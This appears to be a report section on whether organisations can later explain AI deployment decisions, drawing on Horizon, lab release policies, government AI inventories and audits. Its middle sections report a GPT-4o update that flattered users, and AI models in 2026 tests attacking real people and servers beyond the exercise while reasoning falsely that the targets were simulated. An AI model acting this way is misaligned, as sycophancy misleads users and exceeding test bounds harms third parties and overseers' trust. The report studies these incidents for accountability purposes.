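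What the Post Office did when it was told about the faults again can help us choose between the explanations. In 2013 it stopped relying on Jenkins and paid for the review of old cases, as a company that had merely forgotten might do. But in August 2015, with Second Sight's report of 76 affected branches on file, it told postmasters there was "no evidence" that computer faults had caused money to go missing at the branches featured in a BBC programme. Although the statement covered only those branches, it is hard to explain as forgetting.

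Refusal to know therefore better explains the Post Office's conduct from 2010, at least among the people who stopped or narrowed the investigations. Poor handovers probably helped them, since a new director who had never heard of the bugs had little reason to doubt their assurances. Fujitsu is also partly to blame, because it misled the Post Office with a false description of the log when the Post Office finally asked about it.

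### What the customer has to write down itself

A supplier's record of a system's limitations helps the customer only if the customer's staff read it before making decisions. The Post Office had a right to see the known error log, which its supplier kept up to date for nearly twenty years, but its prosecutors did not use the log when they chose which convictions to review. Similarly, if a housing department's supplier had logged that its tool ranked text in poor English too low, the entry would not help the department unless someone there read it before the head of housing signed.

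No customer could have read 218,000 tickets, but Worden searched the log entries supplied to him and found 259 that contained a pound sign, which one person could read in a week or two. The search could miss relevant entries, because engineers sometimes typed "pds" or only a figure in their tickets. Somebody at the Post Office could still have run it every year, copied the entries that affected branch accounts into the company's own files, and recorded who read them and what they decided.

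Such a file would have given Singh a list to check before the next prosecution, and it would have shown an inquiry who had seen that list. An unwilling executive could still have refused to investigate.

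## AI laboratories: launch records and staff departures

A laboratory makes a deployment decision when it releases an AI model, and everyone who builds on the model depends on what the laboratory knew about it. If the housing department's repairs tool ran on a general-purpose model, the model developer's files would hold some of the tool's known limitations, as Fujitsu's did for Horizon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on how they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. These policies began as voluntary commitments, although California and the EU now expect something similar. The policies cover severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and leave out most of the faults that would matter to a council.

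### Who decides on a release

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the colleagues' criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The report needs the approval of the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that competitors already create.

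At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The arrangements may have changed since. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal testing.

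Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. When it introduced version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that staff would write a safety case for a model with dangerous capabilities, and that a corporate governance body would have to approve the safety case before general release. Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves the release of new models, but it is unclear whether this forum also rules on safety cases. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

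Anthropic's policy makes it easiest to identify who accepted the risk. The holders of two posts approve each report, and each post is held by one person, so the report's date is enough to work out their names. At OpenAI or Google, an inquirer would also have to find out who belonged to the leadership or the forum on that day, and who took part in the decision.

Anthropic's policy has no rule for when a new Responsible Scaling Officer takes over. But the company has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering every model then publicly available, so a new officer would have to approve a fresh assessment of the older models within about six months. This has nearly the same effect as NIST's rule for a new authorising official. Once Anthropic withdraws a model, the next report no longer covers it, and nobody has to review its file after that.

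### What an outsider can learn from the published reports

Developers usually record a launch publicly in a system card, in which they report the model's tests, limits and safeguards at release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which concentrate on the overall level of danger. Anthropic (2026) published one on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, with chapters on how the model could cause harm, how the company assessed the risk, and the evidence.

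Those chapters address the second of the three questions, about known limitations. Anthropic also added a dated list of changes to the report three days after publication. One of them clarified that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the system for monitoring the model. A reader of the first version might have thought that they had tried to defeat the whole system. Because the change is dated, an inquirer can work out what Anthropic had told the public on 7 April and what it had told them by 10 April.

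The reasons for a launch are harder to find. Each full Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why, but Anthropic doesn't time these reports to its launches. When it releases a model much more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, though this analysis doesn't have to weigh the benefits. An outsider might therefore wait up to six months for the reasons and then find them in a passage that covers several similar models together.

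| Question | What Anthropic has to publish | What it can keep internal |
|---|---|---|
| Why it deployed the model | Whether and why the benefits justify the risks, in the next full Risk Report | Colleagues' criticisms of the draft |
| Known limitations | Test results, safeguards and remaining risk | Redacted passages, though it must disclose that they exist |
| Who accepted the risk | The two posts that approve each report, in the policy | The decision as the board and the Trust received it |

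Anthropic's policy sets no period for keeping colleagues' criticisms, which are the most likely place for doubts and rejected options to appear. It protects the reports themselves fairly well, because at least 200 employees must receive the full text, so it would be hard to alter a report unnoticed. Until July, the full text went to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed this because some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

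If Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between two reports, and the model qualifies for inclusion, the policy also requires the next report to describe how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable given new information. The company writes this account itself, but it has to do so within months, while most of the people involved probably still work there.

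On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, so the statement is much better evidence of what the company knew in August than anything it might write after an incident.

Anyone reading an old report also needs the policy that applied at the time. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. Two weeks later the company rewrote its policy, and the July version, 3.4, mentions that threshold only in its list of past changes. The rewrite also dropped a commitment to bring the risks of Anthropic's models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. A successor who judged the February decision by the July policy would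 be applying the wrong standard. Anthropic keeps the old versions on its website with their dates, and Google DeepMind lists the four versions of its framework in the same way.

### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. The programmer Simon Willison criticised the company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), which came out on 2 May and describes how the company decided to launch the update.

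Most of the test results supported launch. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch in sessions that staff call "vibe checks", were less comfortable. Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while and researchers were studying related problems.

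OpenAI had good measurements for the update, but a few experienced people were uneasy about it. The company launched it because of the positive signals from users, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The account answers the first question clearly and the second fairly well. On the third, it refers only to "we", without identifying who weighed the testers' doubts against the figures or who gave the final approval. A reader can't tell whether one manager overruled the testers or a committee never discussed their doubts at any length.

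It also shows which evidence would be most likely to disappear. The testers' impressions were the only evidence of a problem, but OpenAI does not describe how the testers recorded them. If they did so in conversation or chat messages, the impressions would be hard to find a few years later, while the test scores and A/B results would probably still be in a database. An investigator in 2030 could then find only evidence that favoured launch and conclude that nobody had seen a problem.

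The cause of the model's sycophancy would be just as hard to reconstruct from separate files. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An investigator who found a favourable test result for each change would still need the results for the combined model.

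OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- It would formally treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release.
- It would publish an explanation of known limitations with incremental updates as well as major launches.

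The last of these changes fills a gap. OpenAI wrote system cards for its big launches, but it expected this update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. It later admitted that the release notes contained too little about what had changed. The housing department made a similar mistake when it extended its tool to mould complaints with only a two-line ticket. None of the announced changes would require OpenAI to name the person who approved a launch or to record the objections that person set aside.

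OpenAI wrote all this within a week of the launch, when the people involved could simply tell each other what had happened. This material is good evidence about the decision, but it does little to show that the company could explain it five years later.

### Reconstructing a test from its transcripts

The software that runs an AI agent can save a transcript, a log of everything the model wrote and did during a task, usually including its written reasoning. A test incident in July 2026 shows how much investigators can recover from such logs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing several models' hacking skills when some went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm.

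AISI's staff reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated scanning and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took the other two. AISI then searched its older tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

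On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine runs, out of 43, in which the model had gone out of bounds. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran the model in simulated copies of the original test and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

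The transcripts showed what the model did, and in what order, far more precisely than any Robodebt inquiry could establish what officials said on 27 February 2015. They included the model's stated reasons, but were an unreliable guide to why it acted as it did. It was useful that two organisations studied the behaviour separately, because each had an interest in the result. AISI had designed the test and left the internet connection open, while Anthropic had trained the model.

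Anthropic had already learned to be careful with the reasons its models gave for their actions after four other incidents, in which models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. In July 2026 it reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had since restarted the models from points within the old transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and checked whether they acted differently. Such experiments require the old model as well as its logs. Stronger evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous.

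The same investigation shows how a complete log can still be hard to use. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. This search missed transcripts from other tests that turned out to have internet access too. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Anthropic's model Claude, which found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

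The January transcripts were more than six months old by then, so a company that deleted its logs at the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act would no longer have had them. Only an outside request for documents exposed the mistake in the first search, because nobody at Anthropic had known those transcripts were relevant.

None of these logs could show why AISI made the decision that made its incident possible. AISI had left internet access open during the test so that the models could download tools. It wrote that with earlier generations of models "this risk trade-off was judged to be acceptable", and that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. AISI's public summary does not include the date of this judgement or the name of anyone who made it. A decision record would have included both, and could have listed the capabilities at which somebody had to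 review the judgement. As with the housing department's manual check, the old reasoning stopped applying without anyone having to make a new decision.

### Departures and dissolved teams

Much of what staff know about a decision is lost when they leave, even though the logs remain on a server. OpenAI has lost several teams and people who worked on safety. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, after both team leaders had left. In October of that year it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in October 2026.

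OpenAI may have filed everything the teams wrote, so these departures do not prove that any record is missing. Robinson's departure could still matter for the second question, because someone who leads the writing of a safety report probably knows which results it leaves out and why. Readers can't learn this from the published text.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 1 October 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Both sides then spoke publicly, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

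OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate an incident in which its agents broke into another company's servers. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

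An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing what the three shared. The dispute still matters for record-keeping, because an outside evaluator's files can survive a reorganisation or a purge of old documents at the company it studied. The quality of those files depends on what employees feel free to tell the evaluator. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, staff may put fewer doubts into future safety reports, and readers won't know that anything is missing.

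A company can protect its legitimate secrets and still tell staff what they may share. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR that permits its employees to give METR confidential information about the company's own four incidents. Employees who answer METR's questions can point to written permission, though the agreement doesn't guarantee that they will be candid.

Former employees are also a source. Anthropic's scaling policy rules out contracts that would stop former staff from publicly raising safety concerns, but it gives them no right to see the documents they wrote. Like the former officials in the Robodebt investigations, a researcher who has left a laboratory could struggle to get documents that support what they remember.

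### Checks on the laboratories' own accounts

The laboratories choose which decisions to explain in public. OpenAI described the launch of the GPT-4o update after publicly withdrawing it. If testers had felt uneasy about an update that then caused no visible trouble, OpenAI would have had little reason to publish an account of it. Readers therefore can't tell from this account how often the company overrides testers' doubts, or how often it is right to do so.

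Anthropic's review of its first year under its scaling policy, published in October 2024, is similarly hard for outsiders to check. The company listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. For example, it finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they could have underestimated what the model could do. An internal report had already recorded this second weakness. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but it judged for itself that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and the public could not read the internal report to check.

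The policy now requires Anthropic to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. This reviewer could discover that nobody had approved a Risk Report, but does not have to judge whether an approval was sensible. Outside experts must review the reasoning in a Risk Report if it covers a model capable of automating AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much that the public could not judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review of any other report. The experts review each report when it is new.

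Neither check would show whether the laboratory could still explain an old decision. Testing that would mean giving the files from a launch two or three years ago to employees who had no part in it, then recording which of the three questions they could answer and how long they took. A laboratory could do this in a few days. An outsider should choose the launch, because the laboratory would be tempted to pick one its staff remember well.

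## How often the records exist when someone asks for them

Public bodies have already faced cruder versions of that test. Researchers have asked them for documents, judges have made them explain their systems, and auditors have checked their registers. Most of the results are poor, and they are hard to compare because each kind of inquirer has different powers and counts different things as an answer.

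### Requests from the public

Anyone in the United States can ask a state or local body for its records. Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 such requests in 23 states for *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They asked about six predictive programs, including tools that assess defendants before trial and tools that forecast crime. They chose the most widely used and best-reviewed programs, which should have made good records more likely.

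The requesters wanted enough information to see what policy judgements each algorithm contained and whether it was useful and fair, but they almost never got it. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both its algorithm, a tool for screening reports of child abuse, and a substantial account of how it was developed.

Brauneis and Goodman traced the failures to three causes. Agencies had not produced suitable records of what they wanted from an algorithm or how they had introduced and tested it. They had not obtained enough information from their contractors. Some trade secrecy claims were also too broad, but this was not the biggest obstacle, because an outsider can usually understand a system's purpose and performance without its code. Even a judge who overrules a secrecy claim cannot make a county hand over a test report that nobody wrote.

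They proposed eight kinds of information that agencies should keep. Most of them help with the first two of the three questions:

| What to record | What it helps explain |
|---|---|
| The general goal of the prediction, and its use | Why the agency deployed the system |
| Which data were relevant and possible to collect | Known limitations |
| Which data the developers left out | Known limitations |
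| What exactly the algorithm predicts | Known limitations |
| The methods used to build it | How the system works |
| The main policy choices | Why the agency deployed it in this form |
| Validation studies, audits and logs | Known limitations |
| An explanation of the algorithm and its output | How the system works |

An agency is most likely to miss the entry on policy choices. For instance, a child-abuse screening tool must balance the risk of overlooking a child in danger against the risk of sending investigators to a blameless family. The person who sets that balance may be a programmer at the supplier who thinks of it as a technical setting. The list does not include the name of the person who accepted the risk, so a county could keep all eight kinds of information and still be unable to answer the third question.

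Requests of this kind show what a persistent outsider can get, which may be less than what exists. An official who replies that there are no records may have searched the wrong folder or not recognised the system from its description. But an injured person is usually an outsider too, so the low success rate is a fair guide to what they can expect without a lawyer.

In a newer, less demanding check in October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) looked at what 23 agencies had published about automated decision-making, which the law authorised all of them to use. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, the reviewers searched agency websites, AI transparency statements and the pages that freedom of information law requires. None of the agencies had published a policy or guidelines on automated decisions.

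RIMPA (2026), an association of records managers, reports that only four of the 23 agencies (17%) clearly disclosed that they used automated decisions, and another two (9%) probably used them without saying so. The reviewers could not identify the remaining 17 (74%) as users from public information. MLex's *43% of Australian government agencies don't mention automated decision-making* (2026) adds that ten of the 23 did not mention automated decision-making in the information they must publish.

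Some of those 17 agencies may have the authority to use automated decisions but not use it. The reviewers worked only from published material, so they could not distinguish these agencies from those that use automated decisions without disclosing it. Even so, the review took place nearly six years after Robodebt ended, and after Australia had held a royal commission into it.

Better websites would only partly help someone asking about the past, because Australian agencies may overwrite old pages when they update them. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* points out that agencies must keep the information they publish up to date.

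### Explaining a formula in court

Courts can force an agency to produce documents and its officials to testify under oath. In two American cases about care for disabled people, this revealed that officials could not properly explain systems they were already using.

Idaho used a formula to set the budgets of adults with developmental disabilities who received care through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The formula was ordinary statistics in a spreadsheet, not machine learning. When some people's budgets fell sharply, they asked why, and the state replied that the formula was a trade secret. They sued in 2012, and the court ordered the state to disclose it. The state had discarded most of the data it had gathered to build the formula because the data had problems. In 2016, a federal judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the formula was arbitrary and violated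 the constitutional right to due process.

Arkansas began using an algorithm in 2016 to set weekly hours of home care, which nurses had decided using their own judgement. The algorithm sorted people into groups by fixed rules and did not learn from data. Some people lost many hours of care, and a legal aid organisation sued. Officials struggled to explain in court how the algorithm reached its results. The lawsuit also exposed mistakes in the software, which did not account for problems caused by diabetes and handled cerebral palsy wrongly. In 2018 a state judge struck down the system because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change.

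Both departments had relied on outside specialists for part of the work, and their own officials may never have understood it well enough to explain. Staff turnover makes this worse, but a department can lack that understanding even on the day it launches a system.

In the Arkansas case, errors emerged when people had to work through, in front of others, what the algorithm did with a particular patient's condition. As a simple precaution, a department could do the same before launch by asking an official to explain each step of one real case, from the form to the final number. If nobody in the room can, the department has found a gap in its documentation while the developers are still under contract.

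A parliamentary inquiry in the Netherlands examined a case in which a record existed but did not become public for years. The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often in full. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly towards a group of parents who had used the same childcare agency, and that it should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo came out only in 2020. The inquiry reported that December, and the government resigned the next month.

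The benefits office used a machine-learning model to choose which applications staff should check, but Palmen's memo was about how officials had treated the parents in one fraud investigation. It was a good record because a qualified person wrote it at the time and stated her conclusion clearly. It didn't help the parents for more than three years because it stayed inside the organisation whose conduct she criticised, much as the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt did.

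Court cases and inquiries give the most detailed picture of what an organisation knew. But they follow serious harm, as with Robodebt, so they can't show how often records are missing.

### Gaps in the American tax agency's inventory

Auditors can calculate how often records exist because they normally start from a list of an agency's systems. The fullest recent example is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) manages AI. The IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025. The public cannot see 65 of them because they were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication.

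GAO found at least one defect in 62 entries:

| Information | Result in the June 2025 inventory |
|---|---|
| Expected benefit to the agency | Missing for more than 25% of uses |
| Current status or stage of development | Missing for nearly 10% |
| Business units involved | Incomplete for at least 10% |
| Date the system went into operation | Missing for two systems already in operation |

The first row matters most because the expected benefit is the closest the inventory comes to a reason for deployment. For more than a quarter of its AI uses, the IRS could not give even the official reason from the inventory alone. Staff may have recorded it elsewhere, in a business case or a contract file, which the auditors' count does not rule out.

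Many entries were also late. The IRS had begun 43 of its AI uses before August 2022, when it first published a list, but did not add them to the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Another 27 appeared several months after work began, and 11 took one to two years or longer. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool for spotting employees who might threaten its systems, but it did not add the tool to the inventory until June 2025. Someone who fills in an entry that late is writing the "expected benefit" partly from memory, and may describe what the tool turned out to be good for rather than what was expected of it.

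Some of the delay arose because federal guidance kept changing what counted as AI. For example, agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Reporting of AI Use Needs More Consistency, TIGTA Says* (2024) reported that the Treasury's inspector general for the tax service (TIGTA) also blamed shifting guidance for most of the inconsistency in the IRS's reporting. The IRS counted 10 uses of AI in August 2022, 68 in February 2024 and 126 in June 2025, partly because people found or relabelled systems they already had.

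GAO and the IRS disagreed about whether each use of a tool needs its own inventory entry, which bears directly on what counts as a deployment decision. The IRS developed a tool to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units later started using it to select returns that looked likely to break the rules. The inventory put all three uses in one entry, and IRS officials defended this because the uses had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries so that the agency could record when each use began and what risks it carried. GAO's approach is clearly better for anyone asking questions later. A taxpayer selected by one of those two units needs to know who decided that a research tool was good enough for that purpose, and a single entry with one start date doesn't show that anyone made that decision.

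The auditors also found systems that were missing from the inventory. The IRS used a company called ID.me to check taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology, and the responsible officials said they had not known its service used AI. The agency's criminal investigators had also not listed several AI tools they had for gathering online information. They said the earlier rules were unclear about commercial tools and that listing some of them might have revealed sensitive information, but they planned to add seven tools to the inventory.

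The ID.me case differs from the four failures set out in the first section, in which somebody knew there was a decision to record. Officials who buy an identity check without realising it contains AI have no reason to ask about its error rates or start an AI risk assessment. Better forms, the usual remedy, would not help them. The IRS could search its contracts for signs of AI, and one official who tested keyword searches thought this was feasible, but the agency still had thousands of contracting documents to examine.

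### What happened when the staff left

In 2025 the IRS went through large staff cuts while officials were asking it to account for its contracts, which unintentionally tested its records. Its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked full-time or part-time on AI. The procurement office lost more than 40% of its staff between May and June, and about 80% of the agency's AI uses involved contractors.

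Between February and June, the Treasury and the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, repeatedly asked the IRS to justify individual contracts. Officials told GAO that some questions were difficult to answer because the procurement staff who best knew the technical details had left. The IRS presumably still had the contracts, but within a few months the loss of these staff had made them harder to explain.

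The cuts also made the inventory worse. Early in 2025 the IRS suspended its quality reviews, in which staff met each system's owner to check that the entry was accurate. In May it began accepting entries that contained only a name, a business unit and people to contact. Officials argued, reasonably, that a partial entry was better than none. But if the contacts leave their jobs, their successors will know little more than that the system exists.

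Poor records may also have led to duplicated work. Two business units had each built a tool to find possible problems in the same tax form, and staff responsible for one tool said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other sooner. This is some evidence for the common claim that organisations repeat work they have forgotten or never heard of, although it rests on what officials told the auditors.

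The newest audit, which TIGTA published on 28 September 2026, covers how the IRS manages AI risks. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the agency had hundreds of AI uses by then and had not yet assessed the risks of some. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, reports that the auditors looked for records of data quality checks in the agency's AI impact assessments. They found documents setting out the testing procedures for one of five cases and no testing documents for the other four.

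Managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had carried out the checks. They acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority. If they are right about the checks, the work was sound but unrecorded, which is the hardest of the four failures to repair. The auditors learned about the checks because the people who had done them were still there to interview. An auditor who found the same four files in 2031 could reasonably conclude that nobody had tested the data.

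Five cases are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample from a larger group, the share of that group with no testing documents could plausibly be anywhere from under a third to nearly all. The IRS agreed with the recommendations and told the auditors that it had already adopted standard procedures for checking data. It also committed to completing impact assessments for the high-impact systems in use as of November 2026.

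### Registers in other governments and departments

Other federal agencies have had similar problems to the IRS. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported any AI uses. The US Department of Agriculture reports about 84 uses and updates its list once a year from what its own offices submit. Its inspector general warned that self-reporting "can create a false sense of security", according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*.

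USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommended that the department review its inventory continually. It also recommended a risk assessment, a decision on authorisation to operate and an analysis of the effects on the whole system before any AI tool goes onto the department's network. Requiring these checks before connection would do more for the record than a better annual survey. Teams can put off a survey or guess at the answers, but they have a strong reason to produce the documents on time if they can't connect a tool without sign-off.

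European governments have similar gaps. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about AI in 2024 and counted 433 systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and only about 5% of the 433 appeared in the public algorithm register. In Britain, central departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 in January 2025. The Dutch and British figures predate the IRS inventory of June 2025, and registers can grow quickly when ministers pay attention to them.

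A department may have an internal file even if its register is empty, and a full register would not show whether the file is any good. In English hospitals, about 70% of digital tools with safety data had neither of the two required safety cases. This is more worrying, because those documents are supposed to contain the reasoning about risk.

Auditors mostly count documents, which makes their results easy to compare and act on, but counting is much less likely to reveal a bad reason or an omitted doubt. If an official entered "expected benefit: improved efficiency" for every tool in a department, every entry would pass a completeness check, and a court could learn nothing from any of them. The field on legislation in the Robodebt cabinet proposal was also filled in, with a statement that no legislation was required.

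### What practitioners report about their own records

Surveys reach private companies, which auditors and information requests mostly do not reach. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, after screening 400 professionals with software development experience. Most of the 100 had no more than five years' experience.

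Their answers were much more positive than the audit findings. Some 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and only 15% agreed that it was failing to record something it should or would prefer to record. 16% said their organisation had found problems in its records, such as missing details, irrelevant material or inconsistencies.

The survey's low figure of 16% is better evidence that few people have checked their records than that the records are sound. An organisation finds problems in its records when somebody tries to use them, and only 11% of respondents said that an outside body had ever queried or challenged theirs. Someone with three years' experience has probably never had to explain a decision from eight years ago. The federal auditors went looking for defects and found them in 62 entries at a single agency. Their result doesn't contradict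 the survey's, and the two come from different kinds of organisation.

The records also tend to be the wrong type to answer the three questions. Automatic records mostly covered customers, usage, performance, operations and finances. Reasons and objections usually have to be written down by hand, but only 47% of the organisations kept any manual records. These were mainly about system design and updates, personal data and general information about the organisation. When asked what their organisation had recorded while building a system, respondents most often mentioned operation and use, followed by design. The published list of common answers doesn't include the name of the person who approved the system or the options they turned down. The question was open and optional, so some organisations may keep such records without anyone having mentioned them.

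Organisations keep records mostly for their own immediate purposes. The most common was monitoring or improving performance, at 74%, and 65% wanted to verify that the system worked or to find faults. Once engineers have fixed a bug, they have little reason to preserve the debugging records for anyone else. At least 19% of the organisations had added record-keeping to a system after deploying it, so those records will begin too late to show what people knew at launch.

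Of the 100 respondents, 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some of this was difficulty with the technology. More seriously, one respondent described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing them after the audit. An auditor there would have found complete and convincing records. The integrity of a record depends on being able to see such edits, which is a good reason to keep a history of changes that the people under review cannot alter.

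Other respondents reported that staff became more careful and more serious about documentation once the organisation required it. Fifty of the 100 said record-keeping had changed their organisation for the better. These answers reflect what people believe about their own workplaces and could not be checked against the files. They suggest that resistance is a problem for a minority of organisations and not an inevitable response to being asked to keep records.

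### The limitations section of a model card

An organisation that builds on somebody else's model depends partly on what the developer chose to publish. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, developers can attach a model card, a short document describing how they built the model, what it is for and where it fails. Model cards are similar to the system cards that the big laboratories publish, but simpler.

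In 2024 the computer scientist Weixin Liang and colleagues published a study of 32,111 of these cards, from a site that then held about 75,000 models. Fewer than half of the models had a card, although those that did accounted for most downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only about 17% had one on limitations and about 15% on evaluation.

The cards date from 2022, before ChatGPT, and the site has grown a great deal since, so the percentages describe the site as it was then. Many of the models were also student exercises or small experiments that nobody would deploy. But a company that now has to explain why it chose a model from the site in 2022 will be relying on cards from that period. It may well learn which data the developer used for training but nothing about the cases in which the model failed, unless its own staff tested the model and kept the results.

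## What happens to records when organisations are restructured

Someone who later investigates an AI tool can use a department's own test results only if they survive reorganisations. Suppose the city merges housing with adult social care, moves the IT staff into a shared digital office and closes the repairs technology board, which had to approve changes to the repairs tool. The tool keeps running, but three units now have a claim to its approval memo, pilot spreadsheet and contract.

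### Who inherits the records

Governments mostly work on the principle that whoever takes over a function also takes over its records. Australian agencies apply this principle under the Department of Finance's *Information Assets*, except when a function moves to a private company. The law then generally requires the government to keep the records. A contractor could therefore take over an AI system without the file that explains why the government bought it, unless someone arranges copies.

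The principle works well for a merger, in which one new body gets everything. A split is harder, because one tool can serve several functions. The National Archives of Australia's *Transferring information following administrative change* gives two agencies that need the same group of files three options. They can divide the files, let one agency hold them all on behalf of the other, or make copies. Dividing them is the worst choice for anyone asking about a deployment decision, since the approval and the evidence against it may end up with different agencies. Copying takes more storage, but it lets each agency read all the files.

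In Britain, The National Archives' *Machinery of Government and organisational change* treats any records the old organisation still has after a transfer as held on behalf of the new one for freedom of information purposes. A request to the new organisation should therefore cover those records.

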